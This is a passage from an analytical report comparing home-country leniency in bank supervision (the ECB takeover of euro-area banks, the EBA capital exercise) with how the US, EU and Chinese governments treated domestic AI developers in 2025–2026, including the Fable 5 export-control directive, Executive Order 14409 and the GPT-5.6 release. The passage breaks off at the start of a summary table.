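A state supervisor's incentives resemble those of a home supervisor, because a national insurance fund covers much of the loss if the state closes a bank too late. The FDIC runs that fund, so it has its own reason to be strict. The Federal Reserve doesn't run the fund but was at least as strict, which suggests that greater distance from the local economy also matters.

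Findings about state examiners may not hold for national supervisors. A state examiner knows that a federal colleague will look at the same bank next time, which probably discourages the most generous ratings. Most home supervisors have no such check, so they could be more lenient than American states. They may also have better-trained staff than a small state's banking department, which would make them stricter. The rotation cannot show which effect is larger. It also cannot show whether state examiners would be tougher on an outsider, because they examine only banks that their own state has chartered.

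Hardly any of the banks in the study were national champions. The largest American banks mostly have federal charters and are outside the study, and their home supervisors are the federal agencies. CSBS argued that the worst leniency was in federal supervision of these large banks, since none of the largest banks that taxpayers rescued had ever been classed as a problem bank. In November 2008, Citigroup's liquidity was still rated 3 when its federal supervisor was close to shutting its national banks for lack of cash. The agency's head explained that the rating took into account the government help that officials were about to approve. CSBS was defending its own members, and fear of a wider collapse explains the Citigroup rating at least as well as favouritism does. Even so, the federal agencies were strict with small state-chartered banks but not obviously strict with the country's biggest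 ones.

A more distant supervisor for a bank like Citigroup would have to come from outside the country. Agarwal and colleagues expected Europe's planned banking union, which would put a European authority alongside national supervisors, to face the same conflict between local knowledge and local loyalty. They recommended fixed triggers for the distant supervisor to step in, especially in bad times and at large banks.

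## The euro area: what changed when the ECB took over from national supervisors

In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 130 of the largest banks in the euro area, which held roughly 85% of its banking assets. A bank usually came under the ECB if its assets exceeded €30 billion or a fifth of its country's annual output, or if it was one of the three largest in its country. Smaller banks stayed with their national supervisors under the same rules, so researchers can compare how the two groups changed. The American rotation study covered mostly small banks, but this comparison includes several national champions.

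### One target, several ways to meet it

Three years earlier, Europe had given large banks a common capital target but left national supervisors to enforce it. In October 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, the EBA told 61 banks to hold core capital worth at least 9% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of June 2012, up from the previous minimum of 5%. National supervisors approved each bank's plan for reaching the target.

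To calculate core capital, a bank starts with its book equity, the value of its assets minus its debts, and deducts items that may not absorb losses in a crisis. These include goodwill, the premium it paid when it bought other businesses, and future tax savings that it can use only if it makes a profit. The bank can therefore report more capital by raising money from shareholders or by reducing its deductions, as in this invented example.

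| | Before | After raising 10 from shareholders | After cutting deductions by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book equity | 110 | 120 | 110 |
| Deductions | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Core capital | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Reported capital ratio** | **8%** | **9%** | **9%** |
| Book equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | 11% | 12% | 11% |

Both methods meet the target, but only the first brings in new money. The bank could also shrink its risk-weighted assets, for example by lending less.

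Gropp, Mosk and colleagues compared 48 banks in the exercise with 143 European banks outside it in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (2024). Between 2010 and 2012, the average bank in the exercise raised its capital ratio by 2.02 percentage points. Lower deductions from capital accounted for 0.80 points of this, more than either new equity or lower risk-weighted assets. After adjusting for differences between banks and countries, the study found that banks in the exercise cut their deductions by more than the other banks did, and the difference equaled 11% of their 2010 equity. The banks that started with the least capital cut deductions the most.

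The price of insurance against default did not fall at these banks compared with the others, and the weakest of them moved closer to insolvency on an accounting measure. This suggests that their lower deductions were not the good sign they would have been if the banks had got rid of doubtful assets. The insurance prices are weak evidence, because they were available for only 11 banks outside the exercise.

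National authorities also made it easier for banks to cut their deductions. In December 2011 Italy let banks convert future tax savings into tax credits guaranteed by the state, which they did not have to deduct. Another Italian decree changed the tax treatment of goodwill, and Intesa Sanpaolo reported that this had added about half a percentage point to its capital ratio. In Italy, Portugal and Slovenia, the state also backed hybrid securities that counted towards the target but were not part of book equity.

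Some of this help had real value because it put public money behind the banks. Much of it came from governments, so it is not simply evidence of lenient supervisors. FINMA's capital relief for Credit Suisse worked in a similar way, but FINMA, the supervisor, made that decision itself.

Portuguese and Italian banks inflated their capital far more than banks elsewhere. When Gropp and colleagues separated out those two countries and adjusted for differences between banks, the average effect in the other countries was small and no longer statistically significant. But the effect still appeared among weakly capitalised banks across Europe.

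Deductions fell more in countries where banks expected to tighten their lending, which suggests that authorities feared a shortage of credit. The researchers found no sign that supervisors had favoured national champions. If anything, the largest bank in each country relied less on lower deductions. However, the exercise included only each country's biggest banks, so this test mostly compares the largest with the next largest. With only 18 countries, the possible explanations are also hard to separate.

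### Choices left to each country

Before the financial crisis, the EU's common capital rules contained 152 options and discretions for national authorities. Some relaxed a requirement for every bank in a country, while others let the supervisor make an exception for a particular bank. For example, a country could treat a borrower as in default after 90 days without payment, or wait as long as 180.

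*Rules and discretion(s) in prudential regulation and supervision* (Maddaloni and Scopelliti, 2019) scores 15 countries on how many of these options they used, with less weight on minor ones. Each extra point was associated with a 0.44 percentage point higher chance that a bank would need public support between 2008 and 2010, so a ten-point difference would correspond to about 4.4 percentage points. For comparison, about one bank in eight in the sample received new capital from the state.

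The two researchers warn that the options may partly reflect older differences between countries, so the link may not be causal. The results for case-by-case exceptions are also mixed, since banks in countries that allowed more of them held more liquid assets and lent less. Options that applied to every bank in a country would also have helped foreign banks' local subsidiaries, so they are evidence more of general laxity than of home bias.

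Even so, national authorities could comply with a common rule and still supervise their banks less strictly than other authorities did.

### The same borrower under two supervisors

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) uses Germany's credit register, a confidential record of bank loans, to study the transfer of supervision to the ECB. It covers 43 German banks from 2008 to 2017, of which 29 were transferred and 14 stayed with the German authorities.

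All 43 banks used their own models to estimate how risky each loan was. The estimate helps set the loan's risk weight, which determines how much capital the bank needs for that loan. Banks have a reason to keep their risk weights low, and supervisors decide whether to accept the models.

Many companies borrowed from both a bank that moved to ECB supervision and one that stayed under its national supervisor, so the researchers could compare how the two banks assessed the same company in the same quarter, before and after the transfer. If the company got into trouble, both banks should have noticed.

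On average, risk weights rose by 5.7 percentage points at the banks that moved and fell by 1.2 points at those that stayed. In the strictest comparison, which held the borrower and the lending relationship constant, the difference was 7.1 points. Assuming a capital requirement of 10.5%, a 7.1-point increase would raise the capital needed for a €100 million loan with a typical risk weight of 47% from about €4.9 million to €5.7 million.

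The banks that moved to ECB supervision also reported a 4.1% higher probability that the same borrower would default. Their actual loss rates did not change compared with those of the other banks, so the ECB seems to have demanded more capital for the same risk.

The effect was larger where the ECB was more involved. National supervisors still worked in the ECB's teams, and because the ECB was short of staff, they made up almost the whole team at many of the smaller banks that moved to ECB supervision. Without those banks, the difference in risk weights rose to 8.4 points.

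Haselmann and colleagues also compared the two groups when both were still under German supervision. The larger banks, which later moved to the ECB, reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than the smaller banks did for the same borrower, even though their loss rates were 0.6 points higher. The gap in risk weights disappeared after the transfer. This is the most direct evidence that a national supervisor had been easier on its biggest banks.

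### Loans to firms in arrears

A bank can also hide a loss by continuing to lend to a company that cannot repay. The company uses the new money to make payments on the old loan, so the bank avoids writing it off. A supervisor that tolerates this is practising a form of forbearance.

Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019), in *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking*, looked for changes in this kind of lending. They combined more than 280 million observations from 15 national credit registers, covering mid-2012 to the end of 2017. They rated each firm by the share of its loans that were at least 90 days overdue.

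After the transfer, the banks under the ECB cut credit to firms with poor repayment records more than other banks did. For a firm with a record one standard deviation worse than another's, the extra cut was about 8% in Italy, Portugal and Spain, the countries in the sample that the debt crisis had hit hardest, and about 5% in the other euro-area countries. In the crisis-hit countries, firms without overdue loans received about 11% more credit from the banks that moved to ECB supervision.

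In a stricter test, the researchers compared loans from different banks to the same firm at the same time. The effect shrank but remained significant in the crisis-hit countries, and it disappeared in the others. So there is little evidence from the other countries that the transfer changed lending to firms in arrears, although the German study shows that it changed risk weights.

As in the American rotation study, the data are confidential and some authors, here three of four, worked for one of the supervisors they were evaluating.

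*Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study with an additional author, still concludes that moving supervision to the ECB tended to reduce risk-taking.

### Timing, size and new rules

Banks knew well before the ECB took over in November 2014 that the change was coming. In October 2013, the ECB announced that it would review their assets first. Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues report in *Stressed Banks* that banks under review cut their riskier securities and lending after the announcement, then bought riskier securities again after the review ended. If a comparison ends soon after the transfer, a temporary clean-up might therefore look like a lasting change.

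Both main studies tested for this. Haselmann and colleagues left out the period between the announcement of the new system and the transfer, and their result held. Since their data run to 2017, a brief clean-up is unlikely to explain the result. Altavilla and colleagues tried several starting dates and found no significant effect in the crisis-hit countries before the second half of 2014. But their data are half-yearly, so this test cannot separate the effect of the takeover from that of the end of the review shortly before it.

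Size is a harder problem, because it largely determined which banks moved to ECB supervision, and large banks might have changed after 2014 for reasons unrelated to their supervisor. The German result held among banks with assets below €50 billion. The researchers also tested a made-up cutoff of €15 billion among banks that had all stayed with the national supervisor, and found no difference between those above and below it.

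They also compared banks of similar size whose ECB teams had different proportions of German staff. Risk weights rose by about 2.2 points more at banks with fewer German supervisors. However, the proportion of German staff differed by only about 3%, and it seems unlikely that such a small difference had so large an effect. The banks with fewer German supervisors were those with subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area, and they may have differed in other ways.

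Altavilla and colleagues restricted one comparison to the three smallest banks that moved to ECB supervision and the three largest that stayed under national supervisors in each country. The result held, but again only in the crisis-hit countries. They found no similar change at large banks in the Czech Republic and Romania, which are in the EU but outside the euro area. This supports the result, though only six banks there were large enough to have moved.

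New capital rules were also coming into force. Most applied to both groups of banks, but the largest banks faced extra requirements, which might explain why they lent less. Haselmann and colleagues therefore repeated their lending analysis without those banks and found very similar results. The extra requirements are a weaker explanation for the change in risk assessments, since having to hold more capital gives a bank no obvious reason to conclude that its customers are more likely to default. If anything, it gives the bank a stronger reason to report that they are safe.

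### What stricter supervision cost

The American state supervisors' objection that stricter supervision is not always better also applies here. According to *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a large central supervisor benefits from economies of scale and a broader view of the banking sector but may lack specialised knowledge.

In the German data, the risk models of the larger banks that moved to ECB supervision became slightly less informative. Haselmann and colleagues scored banks' models by how well they ranked borrowers by risk. A score of 0 means the ranking was no better than random, and 1 means the model ranked every borrower who later defaulted as riskier than every borrower who didn't. The score fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the larger banks that moved, and rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at the banks that stayed under national supervisors. The ECB had made the larger banks more cautious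 but not better at identifying bad borrowers, although their models were still more accurate than those of the banks that stayed.

The banks that moved also reduced their lending to the same firm by about 10% compared with the banks that stayed, and cut back most on risky borrowers. Firms that had relied entirely on the banks that moved had 8 to 10% less debt than firms that had relied on the banks that stayed. Their sales were 4 to 5% lower and their employment 2.5% lower. These are differences between firms, and total lending in Germany did not fall.

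Smaller German banks took over some of the risky business. This could make the system safer, because a small bank is easier to close, or more dangerous, if the small bank is worse at managing risk. Altavilla and colleagues found no such shift for firms in arrears. Those that depended on ECB-supervised banks received less credit overall, so other lenders had not fully replaced the lost credit. Both findings can be true, since a small bank may want a risky customer but not one that has already stopped paying.

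Nobody has established how many of the lost loans were worth making. The 2.5% fall in employment could be a side effect of ending wasteful lending, or a sign that the ECB was too strict with sound companies.

### Favouritism, weak institutions or costs abroad

The evidence that national supervisors were more lenient is stronger than the evidence about why. Haselmann and colleagues considered two possible motives for the German authorities. If the authorities had wanted to protect the local economy, they should have been gentler with banks that had suffered heavy losses. If large banks had influenced them through lobbying or the prospect of jobs, they should have been gentler with large banks. The data showed leniency towards large banks but not troubled ones, so the researchers favoured the second explanation.

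That is suggestive, but they did not observe any lobbying or job offers. Large banks also have more complicated models, which an overstretched supervisor might have found harder to challenge. And the German economy was doing well, so the German authorities had less reason to worry about the effects of strict supervision than the Italian or Portuguese authorities did in 2011.

In the 2020 version of their study, Altavilla and colleagues rejected the idea that locally important banks had captured their supervisors. The transfer had a stronger effect on very large banks, such as those with assets above €500 billion, but its effect was no stronger on the largest bank in each country. A supervisor protecting a national champion would be expected to favour the largest bank even in a small country. The pattern fits better with national supervisors ignoring the damage that a giant bank's failure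 would do abroad, as in the model by Beck and colleagues.

The effect was also stronger in countries that scored worse on World Bank measures of government quality, including corruption and the rule of law. It did not clearly vary with the cost of insuring government debt, a measure of financial distress. This suggests that lasting weaknesses in national institutions mattered more than pressure from the crisis. But when Haselmann and colleagues extended their analysis to the rest of the euro area, using less detailed data, they found that the effect on risk weights was no larger in six crisis-hit countries, including Greece and Italy.

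Altavilla and colleagues have changed their explanation more than their main result. In an early version, they credited the ECB's larger and better-qualified staff and ruled out a change in incentives. In the 2020 version, they emphasised national institutions and bank size. By 2024, they listed supervisors' ability and incentives, and the quality of national institutions, as mechanisms. They measured ability by supervisors' qualifications, training hours and numbers relative to the banks they oversaw.

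The German study, like the American rotation study, cannot test for home bias, because it compares large German banks with small German banks and not with foreign ones.

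## How governments have treated their own AI developers

In June 2026 the US government ruled out licensing AI models under a new executive order, but ten days later it required a licence for two of them. No country yet licenses frontier models the way supervisors license banks, so researchers can't count approvals and refusals as they counted bank ratings. The direct evidence is a few separate decisions, most of them American, in which governments helped or restrained their own developers.

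### The American testing centre

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, set up under President Joe Biden, tested new AI models for dangerous capabilities. In June 2025 President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency inside the Commerce Department.

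CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, concentrating on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also directs it to serve as the industry's main point of contact in the government, represent American interests abroad, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

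The people who test American models at CAISI also have a written duty to help protect those models from foreign rules. The centre has since been renamed CAISSI, but the duty remains in its current mandate, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Iceland's supervisor had no such instruction when it took Landsbanki's side against foreign regulators.

This is good evidence of what the government wants from the centre, but not of lenient testing. Under the same mandate, the centre must look for dangerous capabilities in American systems as well as foreign ones. It also cannot approve or refuse anything, so it has had no opportunity to rubber-stamp a model.

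### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The first severe measure against an American developer came from a dispute over how the military could use its models and had little to do with whether they were safe to release. In early 2026 the Defense Department was using Anthropic's Claude models and wanted the company to drop its restrictions on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could give a foreign adversary a way into military systems. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

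Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation the department had made under a different law.

The dispute shows that the government was willing to seriously harm one of the country's leading AI companies. It is poor evidence about licensing, because the department was acting as an unhappy customer. If anything, Anthropic got into trouble for restricting its model too much. So harsh treatment of a developer is not by itself a sign that a government takes AI risks seriously.

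### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), it scaled back a draft that he had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. The earlier plan reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine a model before its release, and the final order allows 30. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow their releases.

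Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before showing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer may also choose those partners together with the government.

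The 30 days therefore end at the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The order has no provision for what happens if the government finds something alarming. Because the review can't end in refusal, it is close to rubber-stamping, except that the developer doesn't need the government's approval.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The order's opening lines credit American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order also deals at length with defending government computers against AI-assisted attacks, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

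All this favours the developers. But Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. It does not affect the government's existing powers under other laws, including export law.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign person access to it. The access rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

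The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company withdrew both models from all customers to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the statement, the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought the results minor, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce them without a workaround. It also said the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before launch.

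Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts, and thought this action fell short of that. It also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around, so applying the government's standard to every developer would halt nearly every new frontier model.

That argument serves Anthropic's interests, but if almost every model would fail the test, officials can choose which developer to enforce it against. The government had not disclosed the directive when the legal site Just Security analysed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive*, so the public could not check Anthropic's account against the government's.

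The Commerce Department first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives the same dates.

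The Commerce Department forced a leading domestic developer to withdraw its flagship product days after launch, because of a suspected weakness and before any public harm. This is the strongest evidence against the fear that a government would never stop such a developer. By contrast, German authorities took more than five years from the first published doubts about Wirecard to the first complaint against the company.

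But it was a short emergency measure taken without a finished review, and the concern was security at home. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners who might use it against the United States, so the case does not show whether officials would block a model that mainly endangered people in other countries.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would release its GPT-5.6 series first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, and that the administration had pressed for this, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor thought such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

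| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How the government intervened | A binding export-control letter | Pressure on the company |
| When | After launch | Before launch |
| Who could use the models at first | Nobody, then named partners | A limited group vetted by the government |
| Whether the company could lawfully refuse | No | Apparently yes |

In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila newsletter observes that within weeks of the June order, the government had used its "voluntary" system to shape the release of two of the most powerful AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, goes further and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

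No law is known to have required OpenAI to wait, so "licensing" seems too strong a word for what happened. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight, which gave it good reason to agree to wait. Banks in Japan similarly followed the Finance Ministry's informal guidance because the ministry could cause them trouble in other matters. Such pressure can delay a model as effectively as a formal rule, but it leaves no decision that anyone can appeal or cite as a precedent when another company asks for the same treatment.

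### Talks about a government stake

While officials were delaying these models, others were discussing whether the government should own part of the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had privately proposed a government stake to administration officials, and that in April he outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the growth AI produced. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a more radical plan, a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks opposed public ownership and warned against nationalisation.

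The idea fitted existing policy. The government already owned shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, often in return for federal money originally meant to come without such conditions, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The government held 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

By early July the proposal was for the government to take a 5% stake in OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and noted that a stake would give the government a financial interest in its decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to TechSpot. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in Anthropic (PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*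 (2026)). Neither company appears to have reached an agreement with the government by early December.

In NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time", and less willing to enforce safety rules that reduced the value of its investment.

A hypothetical example shows how large the conflict could be. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% government stake would be worth $50 billion. If blocking a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on paper, 500 times the $10 million a year that the United States spends on its testing centre.

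A shareholder also loses money if a dangerous model destroys the company, so a stake gives the government some reason to be careful. But blocking a model brings an immediate and certain loss, while a disaster may never happen or may come under another president. A stake in OpenAI alone would create a further problem, because the government would gain when OpenAI did well at Anthropic's or Google's expense.

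The talks show that officials were willing to consider a government stake in a developer whose product that government was restricting. For now this is evidence only about incentives, because nothing in the talks shows that the prospect of a stake affected any decision about a model.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). It also explicitly avoided restricting open models (which anyone can download and run) after their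 release.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law. But around the start of November, the White House declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

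It makes sense to keep part of such a system secret, because publishing the exact cyber tests could help developers train their models to pass them and could also help attackers. Those risks don't justify hiding which models the review covers or how long it can last. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a foreign authority trying to test an American model would be in an even worse position than the Dutch central bank was with Icesave, since the Dutch at least knew what Landsbanki was offering.

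The testing centre was also becoming less open. In June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre's website does, however, have an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. Publishing assessments of foreign models while withholding those of American ones would be a form of home bias, though one report doesn't establish a pattern. Outsiders can't compare how the centre treats the two groups if its reports on American models stay secret.

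### Self-policing and a smaller testing centre

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI's president and the heads of several other AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name a committee of about ten people to oversee it.

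The accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law. But earlier the same day, Trump had promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology. He described AI as a race with China that would have a winner and a loser, and cited American leadership as a reason not to cooperate too much with Beijing. Governments that promote a national champion rarely state the motive so openly. Merkel's lobbying for Wirecard in Beijing was modest by comparison, though Trump was promoting a whole industry rather than a single company.

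CAISSI, the agency that would have to check the companies' promises, was getting weaker. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, to report to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information). The centre had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. By November it had an acting head, who also ran NIST. Its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

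Critics quoted there feared that the White House might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money, and they may be right about the money. But the EU's reviewers criticised BaFin for reporting so closely to its ministry, and CAISSI's officials would work directly for the politicians who had promised not to restrain the industry.

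The centre's problems are partly a lack of capacity. It has so little money that it would struggle to test every important model even if it were fully independent. The government sets the budget, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so the shortage can't be blamed on that company's lobbying. In Iceland, by contrast, the banks had helped hold down their supervisor's budget.

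### Independent supervision or political discretion

The directive against Anthropic was severe, but it doesn't look much like an independent supervisor's work. According to the newsletter Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which cites Politico, the officials weighing in on the government's response to Mythos included Lutnick, Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several White House aides. The head of CAISI held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

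So political officials had a large part in both imposing and removing the restriction. Without the government's evidence, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic fixed a problem, officials decided there had never been much of one, or the company found powerful allies. Each explanation would offer a different lesson for a licensing regime.

The closest thing to a fair test is a comparison with GPT-5.5, which Anthropic claims could do the same things. If that is correct, the government restricted one domestic company's model and left another's with the same capability on the market. That would be favouritism between domestic firms, which economists' usual definition of home bias does not cover. FINMA's capital relief for Credit Suisse drew the same complaint.

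There are reasons not to go that far. The claim comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from it, and its account covers one demonstration, not everything the two models could do. Officials may have worried about what Fable 5 would do once someone bypassed its safeguards more completely. They also pressured OpenAI two weeks later, which weakens the theory that they were singling out Anthropic. An emergency can also justify acting before the technical staff have finished their work, as bank supervisors sometimes have to over a weekend.

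Still, Anthropic had already been in a public fight with the same administration that spring. No public evidence connects the Defense Department's label to the June directive. But the government published neither a standard nor its reasons, so an honest security decision and a political punishment could have looked the same from outside. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that can delay a model's release can extract concessions from its developer, at first perhaps for good purposes. The Pentagon dispute shows the kind of concession officials might want.

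Congress could reduce this discretion. One bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press. Its supporters would still have to decide who could stop a model and on what evidence. The executive branch can currently stop one but has not publicly answered either question.

### France, Germany and the EU AI Act

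European governments favoured their developers earlier, while the EU was still writing its rules. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build other products. They proposed codes of conduct instead, at first with no penalties for developers that broke them.

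France had Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg. Both companies had warned that strict rules would hurt European companies trying to catch up with American ones. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and held shares in it. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, had invested in Mistral's first funding round. The French state therefore already had a stake in a company whose regulation it was negotiating, while a public stake in OpenAI was only under discussion.

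The three governments also argued that the law should regulate dangerous uses of AI and not the underlying technology, an argument that did not depend on any one company. Italy took the same position without having a comparable developer to protect, which gives some support to this explanation of their position.

They got part of what they wanted. The agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for the most powerful, normally those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Most open models were exempt from some of the paperwork, which suited Mistral. President Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal as a burden on European companies, but France accepted it in February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative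 to the large American companies.

The French government remained enthusiastic about Mistral, and in February 2025 Macron urged the French to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. That July Mistral's chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act. The European Commission refused to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August. Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed the code of practice that helps developers comply with those duties. By then Aleph Alpha had largely stopped competing to build the biggest general models.

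The Commission enforces these duties, rather than the French or German authorities. This resembles the ECB's role in supervising large banks, although the Commission does not license models before their release. France and Germany could soften the law, but they can't quietly apply this part of it more leniently to Mistral. The episode is therefore strong evidence that governments will bargain for their developers, but it doesn't show how strictly they would examine those developers. The Commission hasn't yet proven how strict it will be with a European company either. It gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

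### China's review of domestic chatbots

China has gone furthest towards requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities to offer the public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, oversees the process.

The process imposes substantive requirements. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Many of the risks are political, including challenges to the state and its official values. Others concern discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct.

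The government still wanted a domestic industry. Its first draft of the rules, in April 2023, would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version instead called for effective measures to improve the data, and exempted research that did not lead to a public service. Baidu and several other Chinese companies opened their chatbots to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024, the authorities had registered 302 generative AI services.

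An approval count without a refusal count can't show how strict the review is. A long list of approvals might mean that almost every company passes, or that companies keep retraining their models until they pass. But the list does show that a government can want national champions and still make them change their products before launch. The James Madison Institute describes the review as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens may use and what those products may say.

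China has been strict mainly about dangers to its own political order, so its example is only modestly reassuring to other countries. It also can't show whether the authorities favour domestic firms over foreign ones when the facts are the same, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. The rules cover services for the public there, so a Chinese developer that serves only customers abroad does not have to go through the review.

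## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they carry over to AI

In all five firm cases, the home supervisor had some warning of trouble and at least one lawful step it could have taken but did not. The reasons for holding back varied a lot.

| Firm and home supervisor | What the supervisor knew | What it could have done | Explanation that fits best | Who bore the loss | Who exposed the failure |
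|---|---|---|---|---|---|
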